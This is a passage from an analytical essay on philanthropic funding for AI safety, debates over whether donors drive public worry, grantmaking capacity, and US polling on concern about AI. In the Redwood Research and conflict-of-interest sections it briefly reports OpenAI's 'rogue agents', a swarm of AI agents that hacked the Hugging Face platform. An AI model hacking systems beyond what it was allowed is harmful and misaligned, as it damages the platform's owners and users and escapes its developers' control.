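The funding map is much weaker evidence about where public worry comes from. A grant that Coefficient Giving makes in late 2026 can't explain worry recorded in a 2025 poll. Much of the money pays for technical research, which few voters hear about. A million dollars for studying the inner workings of a language model adds as much to the map as a million dollars of television advertising. To connect the money to the worry, one would need to know how much went into persuading the public, whom it reached, and whether those people became more worried than similar people it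 didn't reach.

The timing doesn't fit the charge well either. Donors have paid for warnings about AI for more than a decade, and Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, observes that only the public's fear is new. On September 8, 2026, an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a series of posts that drew 173 million views. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the salience of AI then rose more in a week than in the previous year. Funded groups may have helped spread the posts, but they had been trying to get that kind of attention for years.

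What people worry about is another problem for Sacks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job losses, while the billionaires talk about something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. If campaigners switch to those messages, Adelstein's point will be somewhat weaker, because donors will then be paying for warnings about jobs as well.

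Johnston makes the same accusation against critics of AI safety advocates. He collected more than 10,000 posts attacking the advocates and found that the attacks surged right after Coxon resigned. Many came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, and Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX". But Johnston specifically looked for accounts that pushed this message, and some of them had no known link to the industry. A surge of similar posts also doesn't prove coordination. He admits that safety groups are well funded too and deserve skepticism.

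Some critics suspect the AI companies instead of the donors. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses the companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that the warnings come from people who want to hold the industry back.

Both versions are about motives, and bad motives wouldn't make the risk any smaller. As Adelstein says, some wealthy people taking a danger seriously isn't an argument against it. Motives do matter when outsiders can't check a claim, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

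Weiss-Blatt also objects to what the money might buy. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (2026), she describes a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that lists 28 ways to verify a ban on frontier AI research, including polygraphs, sting operations and monitoring what people type into AI systems. She regards this as a plan for mass surveillance. The list falls short of a plan, but she is right that a strictly enforced ban would reduce people's liberty, a harm that no safety budget includes. Someone who thinks the risk is large could still share this objection.

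### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine drone safety being handled like AI safety. Society would pay bloggers and recent graduates to study the danger that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people, instead of paying aviation experts to study collisions with passenger jets. Greenwood plainly thinks the risk of extinction is absurd, but someone who puts it at 1% can still accept the distraction argument, that headlines about extinction make the public and legislators forget about biased software or disinformation.

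In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk draw the public's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its present effects on society or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

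The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Across the experiments, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

The experiments were large enough to rule out a big distraction effect. If the participants were split evenly across the three experiments and the three kinds of headline, each group would have 1,200 people. For a worry that half of people share, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would then be about 4 percentage points, or a little over 2 with all three experiments pooled. The experiments could have missed an effect smaller than that.

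Reading a few headlines during a survey is also very different from years of news coverage, and the experiments measured concern rather than salience. People can worry about bias and extinction at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have time for only a few AI bills a year. One issue could draw attention away from the other there without changing anyone's survey answers.

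The result is also relevant to Sacks's charge. If headlines can make people more afraid of catastrophe, donors who pay for such coverage presumably can too. But they would be raising the fear that participants felt less strongly to begin with.

Greenwood's complaint is mostly about money, and these experiments can't settle it. Whether one project takes money from another depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, first came to the foundation to research global public health (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the foundation stopped funding AI work, the money might well go to malaria rather than to studies of biased software.

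Some work on speculative risks also helps with present harms. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds, was one of the outside groups OpenAI called on after a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The two kinds of risk are more likely to compete for attention inside governments, where the same few officials may have to write the rules for both hiring software and runaway AI.

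## The view that support is catching up, and the growth of charitable funding

Many people who work in AI safety now argue that charitable funding has grown so quickly that good projects, and people able to run or assess them, have become scarcer than money. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, there are so few people to assess grants that much of the new money could take years to spend.

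People who hold this view argue that support is growing and that the field may now lack people more than money. Ten more people who could each found a good research group might now be worth more than another $100 million. Those who argue this rarely think the danger is under control. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 are about a three-hundredth of the 1% of GDP that Jones recommends, and its staff say the world isn't ready for what is coming.

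### How fast the money has grown

80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. The table lists that figure alongside older estimates and Coefficient Giving's recent totals.

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the two organizations that did nearly all the work on existential risk from AI |
| 2016 | Perhaps $6.6 million | Spending by more than 50 organizations with safety programs |
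| 2017 | About $9 million | Gifts from all donors |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | The same |

The table understates the growth because the early figures cover the whole field, while the later ones cover only one funder. Even so, the amounts rose by about 50% a year between 2017 and 2024, then doubled, and will now almost triple. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

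Larger grants explain part of the increase. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks, the program that includes AI, were made in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Resolution's first researchers come from that institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group. Resolution wants to use mathematical theory to decide which lines of automated alignment research are worth pursuing, and it hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years.

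The foundation also decides faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman proposed an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and 12 days after the first conversation the foundation approved an initial $10 million.

However, a funder may not pay everything it commits. Resolution says $108 million of its $160 million grant is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The full $160 million already counts toward a yearly total.

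### Other donors

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder, but several others are growing too. The amounts below are for AI safety, as far as anyone can separate that funding from each donor's other causes.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
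| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Some of the 2026 figures are rough. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, reported that its running total rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year. The $350 million figure is a full-year projection based on the second half matching the first. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes. Perhaps a quarter will go to what it calls AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also gives to animal welfare, so its $100 million may not all be for AI.

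The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, is the only donor in the table that isn't clearly growing. It planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds academic safety research, though its wider AI program puts more emphasis on beneficial uses and capabilities work.

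Some research groups draw on many of these sources. FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory, received commitments of more than $30 million during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to over 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main backers were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Georgetown University research center and a fund supported by the AI industry. AI companies also give directly, though on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the British institute's alignment team.

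### What AI fortunes have promised

Much larger sums may come from the owners of AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company has also pledged 5% of its shares to a new fund, and it matches shares that employees give to charity, a program about half of the staff have joined. Roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares are meant for the public good, according to a company announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). That is $300 billion at the listing price, which leaves a little over $110 billion for the employees' pledges and the company's match after subtracting the founders' pledges and the new fund.

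| Promise | Approximate value | What must happen before charities are paid | Amount reserved for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | The founders choose recipients and hand over shares or cash | No stated amount |
| Anthropic's 5% fund | $75 billion | Stockholders approve the fund and the company decides how to use it | No stated amount |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | $110 billion | For many employees, restrictions on most of their shares end next spring | No stated amount |
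| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI | $130 billion | The foundation turns shares into grants | Perhaps $250 million in 2026 |

None of the Anthropic money has to go to AI safety, and the company's fund may spend little on it. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says that safety research will stay inside the business because it also has commercial value. It suggests the fund could make large gifts to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers who lose out to AI. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic will keep control of the shares after it "commits" them. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline.

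The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, already owns a stake in OpenAI that *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued at about $130 billion. But the foundation plans to give less than 1% of that amount in 2026, mostly to causes other than AI safety.

Nan Ransohoff, who runs public-goods work at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that wealth from AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would get $370 million a year, about what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. At 10%, it would get $3.7 billion, more than double what all the donors in the earlier table expect to give in 2026. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which causes a few thousand newly rich people choose to support. According to 80,000 Hours, hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned about AI safety,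 but that doesn't show how much they will give.

Past technology fortunes give reason for caution about how much AI's donors will give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI's donors to feel more urgency. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that critics also think AI companies announce gifts to win over a worried public. Such gifts could still pay for good research, but a donor looking for goodwill may prefer causes more popular than alignment.

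### Charitable funding and capital spending

The companies building AI are also spending more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft put about $410 billion into capital spending in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports that for 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total about $740 billion.

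| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments | $351 million | Just over $1 billion | Almost threefold |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion | $740 billion | 1.8-fold |
| Capital spending per dollar committed | About $1,170 | Roughly $700 | |

By this measure support is catching up, since the ratio improved by more than a third in a year. But the absolute gap widened by about $330 billion. If both sides kept growing at these rates, the ratio would take more than four years to reach one to 100. By then Coefficient Giving would be committing about $100 billion a year, though it has given little more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014. Growth this fast can't last long enough to close the gap unless other donors or governments take over.

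The two figures are not directly comparable, however. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Many of the chips run existing AI products for customers rather than train better models, and some run safety experiments. The safety figure is mostly money for salaries and computing time, and it covers only one charity, leaving out other donors, governments, universities and the safety teams inside companies. Including the other donors listed in the earlier table would narrow the ratio to about one to 420.

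The two kinds of work don't need equal funding either, because a researcher can test a model for dangerous behavior without paying to train it. The ratio is therefore useful for following a trend, but not for deciding how much safety spending would be enough. A better comparison would be between safety research and capabilities research, both inside and outside the companies.

### Dependence on one foundation

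Coefficient Giving provides about 72% of the 2025 total for the donors listed above and about 57% of the total expected for 2026. Its share is still large for one foundation, and the projected fall depends mostly on the rough estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation.

A research group with one funder has to change its plans when the funder does. Resolution, for example, has only one funder so far, though it hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results. Some older groups look for other donors, but a managing director at Coefficient Giving has admitted that this money is harder for them to get. If one foundation wrongly rejects an idea, there may be no other funder large enough to pay for it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that he doesn't expect the foundation to be "overwhelmingly dominant" as philanthropy grows.

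The field has lost a major donor before. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did the charitable fund set up by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

### Dependence on AI companies' share prices

Having more donors doesn't help much if they all own the same kind of shares. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much investors think those companies are worth. In October 2026 Austin Chen, who founded the grantmaking platform Manifund, asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. Chen (2026) reports in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that one person he consulted suggested 10% or more. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose money the field already relies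 on, are heavily exposed to AI too.

If Anthropic's shares fell 80%, its founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, many times what the field now spends in a year. Organizations that had hired people because they expected gifts would be hurt more than others. Another of Chen's commenters thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety money would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That is plausible if shares fall because progress slows, but if they fall because of competition or high borrowing costs, AI could keep improving while the safety budget shrank.

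Donors who own AI shares also have a conflict of interest. If a safety group persuaded Congress to require a long pause in training, the value of its donors' shares and the group's future funding might drop sharply. The group's staff can notice this even if nobody threatens them.

Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. That addresses their private interest, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's rogue agents, gets money from a foundation whose founders invested in OpenAI's main rival. An auditor would normally have to disclose such a tie, though it isn't evidence that the investigation was biased. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict because it owns about a quarter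 of OpenAI and appoints the company's board, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's AI resilience team.

### Whether the field can absorb the money

Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can spend well, given its people and projects. Coefficient Giving says that its work is limited mainly by staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Some years ago, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back the foundation's giving, but also that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

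According to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they handle $1 billion in 2026, each will direct $17 million to $33 million on average. While working at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw grantmakers reject or delay proposals that were probably good enough to fund, because nobody had time to assess them.

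Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at the foundation, took the argument further in a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually stay in an account for another year. This is partly because the foundation increasingly creates the organizations it funds. Its staff identify a gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, design a project to fill it and look for a founder, which takes far longer per dollar than reading applications.

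The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organizations able to use another $10 million each. He also noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He asked why Coefficient Giving can't do the same if this approach works, and why the fund should exist if it doesn't.

Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other funders, some are waiting for a review, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet the foundation's standard. The last reason supports part of Alexander's point. Whether money or people are scarcer depends on how good a project must be to get funded. Under a high standard, money goes unspent while grantmakers search for projects, but the same money would run out sooner if the standard were lower. Another commenter asked why the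 foundation didn't investigate less thoroughly, and Hazell replied that safety funders in general had already become less demanding over the past year.

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that grantmakers were overworked. By his rough count, the field had one grantmaker for every 28 people, or about one for every three organizations of ordinary size. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker objected that this counts people who already have funding, when much of the job is to bring in people who don't. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and argued that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

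Job applicants have reason to doubt the shortage too. MATS, a training program for safety researchers, admits only 4% to 7% of applicants. One anonymous commenter complained that organizations advertise a desperate need for people and then reject nearly everyone, sometimes blaming a lack of funds. There could still be a shortage if the field has plenty of beginners but too few people who can manage them or start something new. Muehlhauser said his own team can hire only so many beginners before it needs more managers.

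Much of the evidence for a shortage of grantmakers comes from people with a stake in the answer. Muehlhauser was recruiting, Hazell was about to join another funder, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Still, a funder that wanted to look effective would be unlikely to advertise a backlog.

Money can also increase the field's capacity to use more funding. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, after a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. It now trains around 100 people in each cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This growth took years, however, and people who expect powerful AI soon may not want to wait that long.

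Spending faster also has risks. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worries that the field has returned to the loose grantmaking of 2022, when FTX's fund let many individuals hand out its money. Coefficient Giving has limited that risk in its grant to Resolution, which may not get the last $52 million if it can't find enough good researchers.

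## Whether the public is worried about AI, and whether it ranks AI above other problems

A foundation can spend more on AI safety without public support, but a government that wants to restrain AI companies or spend heavily on safety needs at least some. Large majorities of Americans say that they worry about AI and that companies should slow down. But very few mention AI when asked which issue they most want politicians to discuss, and its rank among other problems depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

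### How worried Americans say they are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% are not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

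Quinnipiac also asked people what AI companies should do about the pace of development, giving them four options. Thirty percent chose the strictest, which was to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Less than a quarter picked one of the other two options or had no opinion.

Between September 24 and 28, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was developing too fast (76% versus 54%). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds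 that 27% thought the pace was about right, and that people under 30 were more worried than people over 60.

Both polls came less than three weeks after Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic, so they may have caught concern at a high point. But most voters already favored caution before then. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News in December 2025 that they favored a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86% of likely voters in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, barely changed from March. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI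 became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' views worsened the most.

The 73% figure may overstate how many people take the danger seriously, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who put the chance at 1% could sensibly answer "somewhat concerned". The 38% who are very concerned are probably a better guide, and they still amount to about 100 million adults.

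### What the worry is about

Much of this worry isn't a demand for AI safety work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worries mainly about jobs, including his own. He can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Better tests for dangerous models wouldn't protect his job from that. But he also brought up *The Terminator* and said he doesn't know how AI will turn out.

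Many Americans seem to share both of his worries. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac's March poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 7 in 10 people expected AI to cut the number of jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

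When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. Respondents had to choose one danger and many may fear both, so more than a third of the public may fear losing control of AI. The result fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people worried more about immediate harms than about extinction. AI safety work covers both dangers in the poll but needs different tools for each. People worried about a terrorist using a chatbot may care most about who can use a model and what it will tell them, while those worried about runaway agents may care more about whether developers can shut them down.

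Data centers are a separate source of opposition. EconoTimes reports that 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed building an AI data center in their community and 21% supported it. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of registered voters dislike elected officials who back data centers in their area and 8% like them. A campaign against a data center may slow AI development a little, but a resident who objects to the noise or the electricity bills might be content if the company built it in the next state. Some polls would count that resident as an opponent of AI, even if they didn't want anyone to do more AI safety work.

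### How high people rank AI

Far fewer Americans name AI as a top issue than say they are concerned about it. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center asked people to say, in their own words, which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every issue that at least 4% of registered voters named, and AI isn't among them. In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), "Tech/AI" accounts for 2% of the 1,793 adults who got the question, or about 36 people. Some of them may have had social media or another technology in mind. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure for "Tech/AI" is between 1% and 3%.

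AI's 2% in this poll doesn't prove that voters don't care about it, because most issues scored low. The economy took 27% of the answers, and another 27% of people gave no answer or weren't sure. AI tied with crime and social issues, and came ahead of education and the environment, at 1% each. Politicians have campaigned on crime and schools for generations, and the low scores for those issues don't show that voters are indifferent to them.

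Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found in April 2026 that AI outranked guns, climate change and abortion. This is compatible with Pew's 2%. Rankings like Blue Rose's usually come from paired choices, in which people see two issues at a time and say which matters more. Paired choices show how people rank all the issues, while an open question records only what comes to mind first. Suppose every voter ranked ten issues in the same order, with the economy first, health care second and AI third. If a pollster asked them to name one issue, nobody would name AI. If the pollster paired AI with each of the other nine, everyone would choose AI seven times out of nine.

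Closed lists, in which the pollster supplies the issues, have a different problem, because people are more likely to name an issue if it is listed. Pew gave the other half of its July sample the same question with five issues to choose from and a space to write in another. In this half, 19% chose health care and 5% chose education, compared with 4% and 1% in the half without a list. The two halves were presumably much alike, so the list must have produced most of the difference. AI wasn't one of the five issues, and too few people wrote it in for Pew to report it separately.

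A poll that lists AI can still understate concern about it if respondents can choose only one issue. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts which one issue Congress should make its top priority. AI and housing each got 1%, and the conflict with Iran got 2%. In October, when AP-NORC let people name several issues as important to their vote, 64% named the war with Iran and 35% named AI, according to EconoTimes. Many voters probably cared about Iran in May too, but most of them used their only choice on another issue.

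| What people had to do | Poll | Share choosing AI | Other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one issue in their own words | Pew Research Center, July 2026 | 2%, including other technology | Economy 27%, crime 2%, environment 1% |
| Pick one issue from a long list | Navigator Research, May 2026 | 1% | Iran 2%, housing 1% |
| Name several issues that matter to their vote | AP-NORC, October 2026, in EconoTimes | 35% | Economy 85%, health care 69%, Iran 64% |

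Questions that let people choose as many issues as they like err in the other direction, by overstating concern. Before the 2024 presidential election, Gallup had voters rate each issue separately, from "extremely important" to "not important". The economy was rated extremely or very important by 90% of voters, democracy by 85%, and terrorism and national security by 83% (Gallup, 2024). Voters can call every issue important because they don't have to choose between them. A figure of 35% on this kind of question therefore indicates less concern than it seems to, and is roughly half the figure for health care.

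*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest in Gallup's October 2026 ratings. According to EconoTimes, 47% of registered voters rated Iran extremely important, compared with 30% for the construction of data centers. The 30% figure measures interest in one consequence of AI, so it is weak evidence of how important voters consider AI safety.

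On Election Day, about 4 in 10 voters told the Associated Press that the economy was the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). About 3 in 10 chose any other issue. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% of senior congressional staff put AI or data centers among voters' top three issues.

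The best measure depends on what one wants to predict. Questions that allow a single answer are the most relevant to whether AI will decide many votes, and 1% or 2% of respondents name AI on them. Paired choices, on which AI does fairly well, are more useful to a legislator who has already dealt with prices and health care and wants to know which issue voters want addressed next.

### How far to trust the answers

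Concern could be weaker than the polls suggest, because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, especially if they have no firm view. Pollsters call this acquiescence, or agreement bias, and some questions encourage it. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group, 63% of people said that AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", with weapons of mass destruction and blackmail given as examples, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure. To answer no, a person would need to believe that nobody could put AI to any such use in the next few years, so even the head of an AI company could easily answer yes.

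Agreement bias can't explain the whole majority for safety rules, though. If one in five of Quinnipiac's respondents would have said yes to any safety proposal, 66 of the other 80 in every 100 would still support independent standards and 9 would oppose them. For support and opposition to be equal, the bias would have to affect more than three-quarters of the sample.

Questions that make people choose between two positions are a better test, because people can't answer by simply agreeing. Fox News asked one, and 8 in 10 voters still chose the cautious position. The wording was also flawed, because few people like to think of themselves as opposed to being careful. Someone who wanted AI to advance as fast as safety allowed, and didn't much care about China, would have had to choose the careful option.

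Support for stopping AI development altogether depends most on how the question is worded. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both. When Quinnipiac made people choose one option a year later, only 30% chose stopping, and many more chose slowing down. Opinion may have changed in between, but most of the other evidence suggests that Americans became warier of AI over that year. A more likely explanation is that many people will accept a pause if they aren't offered a milder option, and the question that produced the two-thirds figure didn't offer one.

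People also form some opinions on the spot. In an experiment around 1980, George Bishop and other researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and about a third gave an opinion on it. Most people have heard of AI, but few voters have considered who should test AI models or what an independent standard would contain. An answer made up during an interview can still reflect a genuine attitude, such as distrust of large companies, but it may change when the person hears the first good argument against it.

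Voters often adopt their party's view on unfamiliar questions, but neither party has given them a view on AI that they recognize. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The next highest figure among the 12 policy areas was 33%, for the budget deficit. In AP-NORC's September survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI. Opinion could therefore divide along party lines quite quickly once leaders take clear sides. Republicans are already 22 percentage points less likely than Democrats to say AI is moving too fast.

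Still, pollsters with different sponsors and different questions keep finding majorities on the same side, which wouldn't happen if people were inventing answers at random. The polls are good evidence that most Americans want AI companies to be more careful, but they don't reliably show how many would support any particular law.

### How the public compares with AI experts

On most questions, the public is more worried about AI than experts are. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center compared a national sample with about 1,000 experts, whom it found mainly through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the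 experts.

Despite that difference in outlook, the two groups nearly agreed about regulation. Somewhat more than half of each group worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. An expert can expect AI to cure diseases and still want rules to guard against a small chance of catastrophe.

The public is at least as pessimistic about AI in general as experts are. It may take loss of control less seriously than they do, but Pew's experts are a poor group for testing that. Pew interviewed them in 2024, before the strongest recent evidence that AI can speed up its own development. They know more about AI than the public does, but many of them build it for a living and so have more to gain from it.

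### The United States and other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. Similarly, in the poll that David Sacks cited, people in China were far more positive about AI than Americans were.

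American polls therefore probably overstate how worried the rest of the world is. That matters for safety work because an American law does little about models trained in other countries, and the best freely downloadable models are Chinese. If Chinese voters could pressure their government as American voters can, they might push it toward faster development.

However, international comparisons like these measure general feeling, and people who like a technology may want more rules for it. Most people are glad that airliners exist and also want them inspected. A South Korean who is excited about AI in daily life could favor stricter testing than an American who dislikes chatbots. To compare support for AI safety work across countries, a pollster would need to ask about specific rules and budgets.

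### How much of the claim of weak public support survives

Support for AI safety in the United States is weak in the sense that few voters put AI first, but not in the sense that most people are unconcerned about AI or oppose safety rules. AI ranks below the economy, health care and the war with Iran, but probably not below several issues that politicians have fought over for decades, including climate change.

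The polls give less evidence of what people would give up for safety. Quinnipiac's respondents backed independent standards even if those slowed AI development, but more than three-quarters of them wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so they would have seen the slowdown as a benefit. Asking people to pay for safety would be a harder test. The 1% of GDP that Jones recommends would cost about $900 a year per American, and people who support safety standards at no charge might not support them at that price.

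## Why people who accept a risk may not act on it

Many people think human extinction is a real possibility but rank it below most other problems. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction over the next century at 5%, close to the 6% that specialists gave in another survey. But when 251 Americans ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. In a separate survey, 92% of those who answered said humanity could do something to reduce the danger.

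Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people who believe a risk is real may not make it a priority. Most of their experiments concern extinction in general or climate change, so it is less certain how well the results apply to AI.

### Scope insensitivity

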